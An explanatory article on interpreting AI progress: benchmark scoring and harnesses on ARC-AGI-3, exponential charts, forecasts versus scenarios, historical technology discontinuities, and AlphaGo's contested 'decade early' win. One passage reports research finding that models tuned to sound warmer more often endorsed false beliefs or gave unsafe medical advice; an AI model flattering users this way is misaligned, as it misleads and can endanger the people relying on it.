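# Public understanding of where AI capabilities are heading, and why sudden performance jumps are hard to forecast

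## How AI progress is measured and reported to the public

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly by testing AI systems and comparing the scores over time. Few people outside the field see those tests. Most voters, journalists and legislators are not experts and cannot check technical claims about AI directly. They see the results as a percentage in a headline, a rising line on a chart, or a predicted date for machines to match human professionals. Their expectations for the coming years depend a good deal on how they read these figures, which can change greatly within months.

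In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few keys and a pointer, and must work out the goal without instructions. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that untrained people could solve all the games and that the best AI model scored 0.50%. OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. The model scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

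Someone who hears both numbers cannot safely assume that the climb will continue through the following September, or dismiss it as puzzle games, without knowing what the numbers measure.

### What lies behind a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. For each level of a game, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a fairly good human player needed by the number the machine needed, and squares the result. If the human took 10 actions and the machine took 20, the machine earns (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. Later levels count more than early ones. A score of 62.7% therefore does not mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games.

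The claim that "Humans can solve 100%" of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

Claude Opus 4.6, from the company Anthropic, scored the 0.50% in March. It was then a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Models lose that label as better ones appear, and by September it applied to Astra. Plotting the best score at each date gives a *capability trajectory*, the path over time of what the best AI systems can do on a stated measure. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September.

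A model can seem like a large advance on one measure and no advance on another, so claims about AI progress can mislead when they leave out the measure. TNW's trade-press article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives an example. OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own set of tests, gave Astra 61 points on its general index at launch, the same as the previous model.

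A model's test score depends partly on its *harness*, the software that sets its tools, memory, number of attempts and budget. The harness that ARC Prize used in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's staff ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised the older material. The same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

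Harnesses also affect when a benchmark reaches *saturation*, the point at which the best systems score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six settings of reasoning effort. With ARC Prize's own minimal harness, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With a second harness, which uses OpenAI's memory features, all six were between 96.7% and 99.9%. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND whose text was largely drafted by language models. With the second harness, ARC-AGI-3 saturated in under six months.

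### Why steady growth can look like a sudden rise

Many AI charts show quantities that grow exponentially. The usual measure of their pace is the *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, a doubling time of just over five months.

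How such growth looks depends on the vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a *logarithmic axis*, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles ten times, and someone draws it both ways on a chart 100 millimetres tall:

| Doublings so far | Quantity | Height on an ordinary axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
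|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 mm | 0 mm |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 mm | 20 mm |
| 5 | 32 | 3 mm | 50 mm |
| 7 | 128 | 12.5 mm | 70 mm |
| 9 | 512 | 50 mm | 90 mm |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 mm | 100 mm |

If a quantity starts at *a* and has a doubling time of *T*, its value after time *t* is *a* × 2^(*t*/*T*). The logarithm of that value is log *a* + (*t*/*T*) × log 2, which rises by the same amount over equal periods of time. The quantity therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the line is steeper when the doubling time is shorter.

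On an ordinary linear axis, the line stays near the bottom for half the chart and then rises steeply, although the pace of doubling never changed. The bend is an effect of how the chart is drawn, and its position depends on where the chart ends. If the same chart stops after the seventh doubling and is stretched to full height, the fifth doubling moves from a height of 3 millimetres to 25, and the line appears to take off just after it.

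Logarithmic axes can also mislead readers by making large errors look small. If someone predicted 1,024 and the actual figure was 512, the error spans half the height of an ordinary chart that runs from 0 to 1,024, and a tenth of the height of a logarithmic chart that runs from 1 to 1,024. But logarithmic axes show changes of pace well, because a straight line that bends upward means the doubling time has shortened.

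Percentage scores fit badly on either kind of chart because they cannot exceed 100%. The ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months, which is almost exactly seven doublings. An eighth would put it at 125%, so the line has to flatten even if models keep improving, and a plateau next year would not by itself show that AI has stalled.

### Scores, trends, forecasts and scenarios

News about AI progress mixes four kinds of statement that rest on different evidence. A *measured score* records one system's result on one test, with one harness, on one occasion. It is the firmest of the four but still easy to misuse. TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two results came from different harnesses.

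A *fitted trend* is a curve drawn through past measurements, such as the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Extending it to 2030 requires assuming that the growth continues. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption when they write that, if the trend holds until then, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times more computing power (five years of fivefold growth gives a factor of 3,125). Leaving out the "if" would turn this into a prediction they did not make. New measurements can also depart from the trend at any time. Sarma and colleagues note that in December 2025 METR, a research group that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, put one model above the earlier trend.

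A *forecast* gives the probability that a defined event will happen by some date. In a Forecasting Research Institute study cited by Bengio and colleagues, experts saw a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027 on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Readers may confuse the 50% probability with the 55% score, and a headline saying that experts "expect" 55% would leave out that they thought a shortfall just as likely. By September 2026 OpenAI's launch post for Astra listed an Anthropic model at 83% on FrontierMath, TNW reports, without saying which problems the figure covers. Models had probably passed 55% early, but one outcome cannot prove a 50% forecast right or wrong, since the forecast allowed for both.

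A *scenario* describes a way the future could go and need not come with any probability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, worked out four for AI in 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce:

- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960.
- Progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones.
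- Progress continues at its recent rapid pace, as computer chips improved for five decades.
- Progress accelerates, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020.

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and report little agreement among experts about which is most likely. Someone who reads about only the last could easily mistake it for a forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios, just as a defence planner prepares for a dangerous contingency without waiting for everyone to agree on its odds. This is sensible advice for planners, but it is less useful to a citizen who wants to know what will probably happen, because people can check a forecast against later events, while a scenario that nobody called likely is not proved wrong if it does not happen.

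When Astra launched, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that people looking back might date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "about this time". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported his remark alongside the 99.9% score on ARC Prize's benchmark. Brockman was guessing how people would later judge this period, and he gave no probability and no test that could settle the question. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, wrote that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

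### What a system does in a test and what it does in use

Even a sound benchmark score does not show how well a system works outside the test. Benchmark tasks tend to be self-contained, with answers that a program can check, whereas ordinary work involves missing information, colleagues and unwritten standards. ARC Prize says its own games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

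Bengio and colleagues collect several cases that show the difference. In one study, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks when they used AI, but believed it had made them faster. The most worrying case for anyone who relies on benchmark scores involved models that developers had adjusted to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. All this work predates the models of late 2026, so the sizes of these effects may well have changed.

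Tests can also make a system look less capable than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI says it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed with a different harness. Existing capabilities may also take years to come into general use. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training.

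Non-experts learn about AI results in several ways. Companies announce them at launch, as OpenAI did for Astra in a post that quoted ARC Prize's president on "human parity on the benchmark". Evaluators, including METR, the research organisation Epoch AI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, publish charts and tables such as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In surveys, AI researchers and practised forecasters say when they expect particular milestones. Governments commission official reports such as the *International AI Safety Report*. News outlets cover all of these. The Decoder reported at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that every frontier model scored below 1%, and Live Science wrote about Astra's results for general readers six months later. People can also form impressions from their own use of AI. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026,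 according to Bengio and colleagues.

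## What counts as a sudden jump

A *sudden jump* is a single advance on a stated measure that arrives well before the date the earlier trend implied. Anyone who claims that a jump has happened therefore needs to name the measure and describe the earlier trend. Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 looks like a jump from the 0.50% of six months earlier, but whether it was one depends on what people could reasonably have expected by September, and the benchmark is so new that there are few past results to base expectations on.

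### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) studies historical technology records and measures a jump by how many years early the advance came. A jump of 10 to 100 years is *moderate*, and one of at least 100 years is *large*. The researchers also judged whether each jump was *robust*, meaning that it clearly broke with an established trend. When earlier results are few or scattered, a new result that misses the best-guess trend line is not very surprising.

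Suppose a record stands at 20 and reaches 50 one year later. If the record had been rising by 2 points a year, the extra 30 points amount to 15 years of progress. One year actually passed, so the advance came 14 years early. If the record had instead been growing by 10% a year, it would have needed about 9.6 years to get from 20 to 50. The same advance then came about 8.6 years early and no longer meets the 10-year bar. The general rules are:

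- For a straight-line trend, years early = (new record − old record) / yearly gain − years elapsed.
- For an exponential trend, years early = log(new record / old record) / log(1 + yearly growth rate) − years elapsed.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts the years elapsed, so a record that goes unbroken for a century and then catches up with its old trend in one step does not count as a jump. It also requires at least two earlier results, since one result can't establish a trend. The researchers normally assume the trend is a straight line or an exponential, and choose between them by eye.

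The 10-year bar suits ships and bridges better than it suits AI. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a training run that came ten years early would need almost ten million times the compute the trend predicted for its date. A run that used 100 times as much compute as a record set one year earlier would be less than two years early, though few people in the field would call it ordinary. For AI, it is more useful to report how many years early an advance came than to report only whether it passed the bar.

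### Fast progress, changes of pace and surprises

A quantity that doubles every five months grows fast, but no doubling is a jump if it follows the existing trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies this reasoning to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better AI systems. Each step would come only a little faster than the last, so strictly there would be no jump, although the people living through it might not notice the difference. AI Impacts also excludes the first example of anything, because when a count has always been zero, a rise to one equals infinitely many years of progress at the past rate.

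A jump moves a record to a higher level at once, whereas a lasting increase in the growth rate makes it climb more steeply from then on. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year until about the time of the first jet-propelled cars, and then by 164 miles per hour each year. None of the records came more than ten years ahead of a straight-line trend through all the earlier ones, although four did if the history is split into several shorter trends.

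Whether progress seems sudden depends on what observers compare it with. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets out an argument that even steady progress could surprise everyone. By most objective measures, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is vastly larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore get from average person to Einstein in a day. People who compared AI only with humans would see no progress for decades and then an apparent leap, even though the pace had never changed.

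### How the curve and the scale change the answer

The size of a real jump can depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron steamship *Great Eastern* had about six times the volume of its nearest rival when it was launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, for lack of a long record of ships in general. If the size of those warships was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* came 416 years early by cargo capacity and 407 years early by weight.

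The warships had actually grown along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a fixed date. AI Impacts fitted such a curve to cargo capacity, and it becomes infinite in about 1869. Since the curve implies that ships of any size would exist by then, a ship of 1858 could be at most 11 years early. The *Great Eastern* comes out at 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure. Both curves have drawbacks, since the exponential fits the old data less well and the hyperbola predicts something impossible.

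Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* gives 41 years for the same ship. Sempere, an independent researcher, compared ships by length and counted the years until a longer passenger ship appeared in 1899. This figure measures how long the record lasted, which is not quite the same as how early it was set.

The scale of measurement matters as well. Chess organisations rate players with the *Elo system*, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. If player A's rating is *d* points above player B's, A's expected score per game is

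1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.56), or 64%. The system uses only the difference between ratings, so a rise from 1,500 to 1,600 counts the same as one from 2,500 to 2,600.

The computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that another scale works just as well as Elo. Each player's rating on this scale is 10 raised to the power of their Elo rating divided by 400. If two players are rated *X* and *Y*, the first player's expected score is *X* / (*X* + *Y*), the same prediction Elo gives. But a program that gains 50 Elo points a year, which Felten gives as the historical rate, improves by a third every year on the new scale, so its growth is exponential instead of linear.

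Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it in arguments about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sets its player classes 200 points apart. These are good reasons not to switch scales to support a particular conclusion, but they don't prove that 200 points near the top represent as much extra intelligence as 200 points near the bottom.

The size of a jump, measured in years ahead of the trend, stays the same when the scale changes, as long as the fitted curve changes with it. Fitting a straight line on the wrong scale distorts that size. Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points a year for ten years and then 300 in a single year. On the Elo scale, the program is 5 years ahead of the trend. On the exponentiated scale, a straight line through the same first ten years puts it 48 years ahead.

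In Sempere's figures for the fastest trip around the world, Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit came 1 year earlier than the trend predicted if the measure is travel time, and 27.5 years earlier if it is the logarithm of travel time, which treats every halving as equal progress. The first version is flawed, as Sempere notes, because its straight line would soon have predicted negative travel times.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, writing about DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, objected that looking for sudden jumps is useless because someone can always find a measure afterwards on which progress looks smooth. This is a fair objection to measures chosen after seeing the result. People can also construct measures that jump. AI Impacts excluded such measures, giving the example of the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street after her household found a cheaper shop. The best protection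 against both problems is to choose a measure people already cared about and report the result on more than one scale.

### Two smooth cases in AI

AI Impacts examined two AI trends closely, and neither contained a jump equal to ten years of progress. *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. From 1984 to 2018, the best program's Elo rating rose almost in a straight line. The largest jump, in 2008, put the rating four years ahead of the trend. It coincided with a strong new program, Rybka 3, and the association's switch to faster computers, so part of the jump came from the change in how programs were tested.

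In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament conditions, and the press covered it heavily. The Swedish list shows that ordinary chess programs improved steadily before and after the match, though it cannot show whether Deep Blue, a special-purpose machine, was ahead of its time. At 50 points a year, a program took about four years to cross each 200-point class of human player, so chess programs passed through the human range gradually.

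The second case is AlexNet, an image-recognition program that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25% of the images, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet 3 years ahead of the trend when progress is measured by error rate, 4 by its logarithm and 6 by its reciprocal. The researchers thought the last two scales more plausible, because cutting errors from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%.

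All three answers are under ten years, but they rest on a trend only two years long, which is too short to reveal its shape. AlexNet was an important result, but it did not arrive decades early, and such a short trend could not have shown this clearly if it had. Both cases also ended before today's language models existed.

### How common large jumps are

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from book production to superconductors. It found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, but many were in trends too irregular for the jump to mean much.

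| | All jumps of 10 years or more | 100 years or more | Robust | Robust and 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last column, as one event can affect several trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

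- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

The size of a jump is a poor guide to its importance. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, compared with a previous known record of about 1 mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend for US syphilis deaths, which were already falling. The first telegraph cable carried a 140-character message far faster than earlier methods, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered a text of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

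Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Grace counted an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for product features and 0.7 for the rest. If AI is similar, scores on narrow tests should jump more often than the systems' overall usefulness.

AI Impacts treats the 32% figure as at best an upper bound on how often an arbitrary trend makes a large jump, because its search favored technologies that had jumped. The researchers started with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched for graphs with sudden rises, and offered rewards, which Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* puts at $50 to $500 each. They then kept the cases for which they could find data.

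Sempere tried to avoid this *selection bias* by starting from 50 technologies on a general Wikipedia list, whose editors had probably not been looking for jumps. He thought 19 had made a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the 50 technologies). He then assumed about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 technologies, or 8%.

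The lower estimate is more relevant to technology in general, but it is less reliable than it looks. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgment. For example, he credits the Wright brothers with a big jump in aviation without measuring it against a numerical trend. He also took the factor of a third from AI Impacts' 32%, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

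Both estimates cover a technology's whole history, which can last for centuries, so the chance in any one year is far smaller. Grace found that trends averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years. But such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend, so a forecaster who ignores them will usually be right but occasionally very wrong.

### What tends to follow a jump

Some jumps begin a period of faster progress. The 1987 superconductor worked at over 90 kelvins, 140 years earlier than the previous trend predicted. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvins a year. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the link is real, someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress soon.

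Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and AI Impacts' method may create part of the link. The researchers compare the first result of a faster period with the old, slower rate, and they normally recognise a new trend only after two surprising results in a row. If progress speeds up from 1 unit a year to 20, the first new record, a year later, will represent 20 years of progress at the old rate. The researchers would count that as a 19-year jump, even though only the pace changed.

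Some jumps also led to no further gains for a long time. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and more than forty years passed before any ship exceeded its tonnage. The Egyptian pyramids kept getting taller for about a century after Djoser's, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years after that.

### How steady progress can cause a jump

Several of the largest jumps happened because a new technology had to pass a threshold before it counted. Steamships took more than 10 days to cross the Atlantic in the late 1830s and about 6 by the 1870s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. They kept getting gradually faster until the First World War. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across nonstop at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculates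 that this came 351 years earlier than the previous trend predicted.

Aeroplanes had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' first powered aircraft, in 1903, could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, its speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Over the next 16 years, aircraft gained both speed and range, but none of the extra speed appeared in the transatlantic record. When their range reached 1,600 miles, 16 years of speed gains entered the record at once.

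A jump of this kind can be foreseeable. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. As Grace points out, someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted that the first missile able to make the crossing would break the record by a wide margin. The Soviet R-7 did so in 1957, about 500 years earlier than the previous trend implied. Predicting this would have required tracking rocket speeds, though, because the transatlantic record included no rockets until one broke it.

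There was much less warning before nuclear weapons. They also depend on a threshold, the critical mass of material that sustains a chain reaction, but scientists did not understand that such weapons were possible until shortly before governments began to build them. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight, and the first nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful as the best of them.

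AI could face similar thresholds in practical use. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to be safe in every respect before regulators allow it on the road. By then it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling safety would jump when such cars became common. The researchers doubt that this effect is usually large, because people can often use a new technology alongside the old one before it is ready to replace it. A car that warns its human driver about bicycles would provide some of the safety gain earlier and make the later jump smaller.

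## Computer Go and the surprise of AlphaGo

Chess programs improved gradually from the level of weak human players to beyond that of the best, and Go programs seemed to be doing the same, but much more slowly. Then in March 2016, AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in the world. Its makers said this came a decade earlier than experts had predicted. How early it was depends on which predictions and past results you compare it with.

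### The two matches

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player can start with a *handicap* of extra stones on the board, so the handicap a program needs to beat a professional is a rough measure of its strength.

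DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo. In October 2015 the program played the European champion, Fan Hui, behind closed doors and won all five formal games. No program had beaten a professional without a handicap before. On 27 January 2016, DeepMind announced the result and an upcoming match against Lee Sedol, a far stronger player. Fan was not among the world's top 300, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. Lee studied the five games and predicted that he would win 5–0 or, at worst, 4–1, but AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul.

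Go has far too many possible continuations for a program to check them all. Since 2006, the best programs had used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, counts the wins, and concentrates on the moves that win most often. In *Computer Go Research* (2015), a conference talk given before the October match, the Go researcher Martin Müller explained that the average of a hundred random games is informative even though a single one reveals almost nothing.

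Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, describe how DeepMind added two neural networks to this search:

- The *policy network* suggests promising moves, so the search can ignore most of the others. It learned from 30 million moves by human experts until it could predict the expert's choice 57% of the time, and then improved by playing against itself.
- The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to follow every line to the end of the game. It learned from games of self-play.

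Running on a single machine, AlphaGo lost only one of 500 games against the best other programs. It could give them four free moves at the start and still beat them.

### Was it a decade early?

People had made very different forecasts of when a program would beat the best players, or at least beat a professional without a handicap:

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
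| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | Perhaps 100 years or more | About 2097 |
| 2007 | Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer | About 10 years | About 2017 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend | 4 years | 2015 |
| 2012 | Audience at a computing conference | 10 years or more, with one dissenter | 2022 or later |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of the program Crazy Stone | "Maybe ten years" | About 2024 |
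| 2015 | Michael Bowling, developer of a leading poker program | 5 years at most | By 2020 |
| 2015 | Simon Lucas, game AI researcher | Under 10 years | Before 2025 |

Hut was a Go enthusiast who didn't build Go programs. A New York Times reporter quoted him in 1997 and again in a 2016 article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted. His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. This was good evidence that the programs were weak, but it didn't show how fast they were improving.

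The 2012 forecast came from a show of hands at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary. The organisers expected about 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, but the whole audience could vote. The moderator counted down in ten-year steps, and people laughed at the one man who chose less than ten years. The poll was a poor one, because some people may have read "10 years" as "within 10 years" and others as "about 10 years", and many never raised a hand. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, had also just warned the audience that such forecasts tend to be too optimistic. His own forecast for chess had been 2011, which was 14 years too late.

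Coulom's estimate deserves more weight because he had devised the search method that the best programs used. But he added that he did not like to make predictions, and others repeated the figure without this caution. Big Think, summarising the magazine article that quoted him, wrote that "Experts predict" computer dominance was at least 10 years away. Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had predicted at least another 10 years, but named no survey. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) still says the win came a decade before "many experts thought possible".

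Many people in the field were surprised. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, a 2016 piece featuring Olivier Teytaud, who worked on the Go program MoGo, also reported that nobody had expected such progress for about another ten years. But Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match with Lee, knew of no rigorous attempt to measure what experts as a group believed. He had asked Bowling himself, and Brundage reports that a gathering of game AI experts had generally agreed a year or so earlier that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. AlphaGo was therefore "a decade early" relative to some prominent guesses, but other informed guesses were much closer.

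### What the match results showed

Go had no regular rating list like the one AI Impacts used to measure progress in chess. The closest substitute is a list that the website computer-go.info keeps of public matches between people and leading programs. The early results are hard to interpret, because people who learned a program's weaknesses could beat it even at very large handicaps. In 1997 the program HandTalk won two of three games against trainee professionals with 11 extra stones. A year later Müller gave another leading program, Many Faces of Go, 29 stones and still won.

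Programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were harder to exploit, so the results from 2008 onwards are more useful. That year MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with eight extra stones. In March 2012 Zen needed four to beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan. At that pace of one stone a year, programs would have matched top professionals in about 2016.

Then progress seemed to stop. Programs still needed about four stones from 2013 to 2015. Müller wrote in 2015 that they sometimes won with four and lost with three. Brundage points out that Yamashita would probably have pushed his date back if he had redone the calculation after this slowdown. Yamashita's forecast missed by only one year, but a forecaster using the same method with newer data might well have done worse.

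The pause also makes the size of AlphaGo's jump uncertain. The program could give its rivals four free moves and still win, so it was at least four stones stronger. If the trend was one stone a year, as in 2008–2012, that lead equals four years of progress. If the trend was a straight line from eight stones in 2008 to four in 2015, or only 0.57 stones a year, it equals seven. Four stones is a minimum, and the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines was even stronger, so the jump could have been equal to a decade of progress. But the results do not establish that figure, and seven years of patchy data cannot show which trend was right.

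### Hardware, data and effort

Brundage argued that AlphaGo looked more sudden than it was because observers compared a large, well-equipped project with small ones. The projects differed partly in their chips. Central processing units (CPUs) are general-purpose chips, while graphics processing units (GPUs) do many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Strength |
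|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly under 48 | None | Among the best earlier programs |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3, largest version | 8 | 64 | 5 dan on a Go server |
| AlphaGo, smallest tested version | 48 | 1 | Barely above Crazy Stone and Zen |
| AlphaGo, main single-machine version | 48 | 8 | Lost 1 of 500 games to other programs |
| AlphaGo, largest tested version | 1,920 | 280 | Professional |

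In DeepMind's tests, extra hardware raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000. A player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 99%. Hardware alone therefore took the same basic program from amateur to professional strength. The version with the least hardware might not have beaten the newest Zen.

Brundage concluded from this that human skill may occupy a fairly small band of the possible range, and that the size of a jump may depend on when somebody decides to pay for it. If DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step on the hardware of that time, though they would probably have fallen short 10 or 20 years earlier. He also extended the relationship between GPUs and Elo to the longer thinking time of the Lee match, got a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's own, and concluded before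 the match that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

But hardware cannot be the whole explanation. Facebook's program used eight times as many GPUs as the single-machine AlphaGo and was much weaker. MoGo ran on up to 720 processor cores in 2011, and Müller mentions a version of Fuego that could use up to 2,000, but neither came near professional strength. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, notes that faster processors hardly helped Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because the methods of the time could not take advantage of them. Extra chips helped AlphaGo so much because its networks and search could turn them into better play. Brundage himself thought AlphaGo would probably have been somewhat ahead on equal hardware, but nobody had run that comparison.

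Brundage's second adjustment was for data. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games, and he thought its strength might depend on them. This point weakened in 2017, when DeepMind revealed AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May. Human games may still have helped DeepMind succeed as early as 2015.

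The adjustment for effort has held up better. Between 15 and 20 people, including Go specialists, built AlphaGo, whereas one or two people at Facebook had built its rival. Müller complained in 2015 that there was "no coordinated effort to build a top program" and that many authors published too little. When a large company made such an effort, some departure from a trend set by tiny teams was to be expected.

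### Yudkowsky's opposite reading

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thought the result deserved more alarm. He said it put computer Go at least a decade ahead of the trend, and took it as evidence that a new algorithm can produce a sudden gain in ability.

In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he accepts that AlphaGo contained very little new technology. Its mathematics, network components and training methods mostly had close precursors. But an earlier system with 19 of the 20 insights that a later one needs does not necessarily have 95% of its ability. AlphaGo's predecessors form a smooth series in technique, he wrote, but "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". The ordinary ingredients therefore don't show that the result was gradual. They may even make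 forecasting harder, since a small addition to familiar methods attracts little notice beforehand.

Müller's talk helps explain how this could happen. A neural network with no search played "much nicer looking" Go than his search program, Fuego, but made a few blunders in every game. Search could catch some of those blunders, and the network could supply the judgement that random games lacked. Müller listed combining the two as an unsolved problem. When each method can cover the other's game-losing weakness, combining them can add far more strength than either had gained in years.

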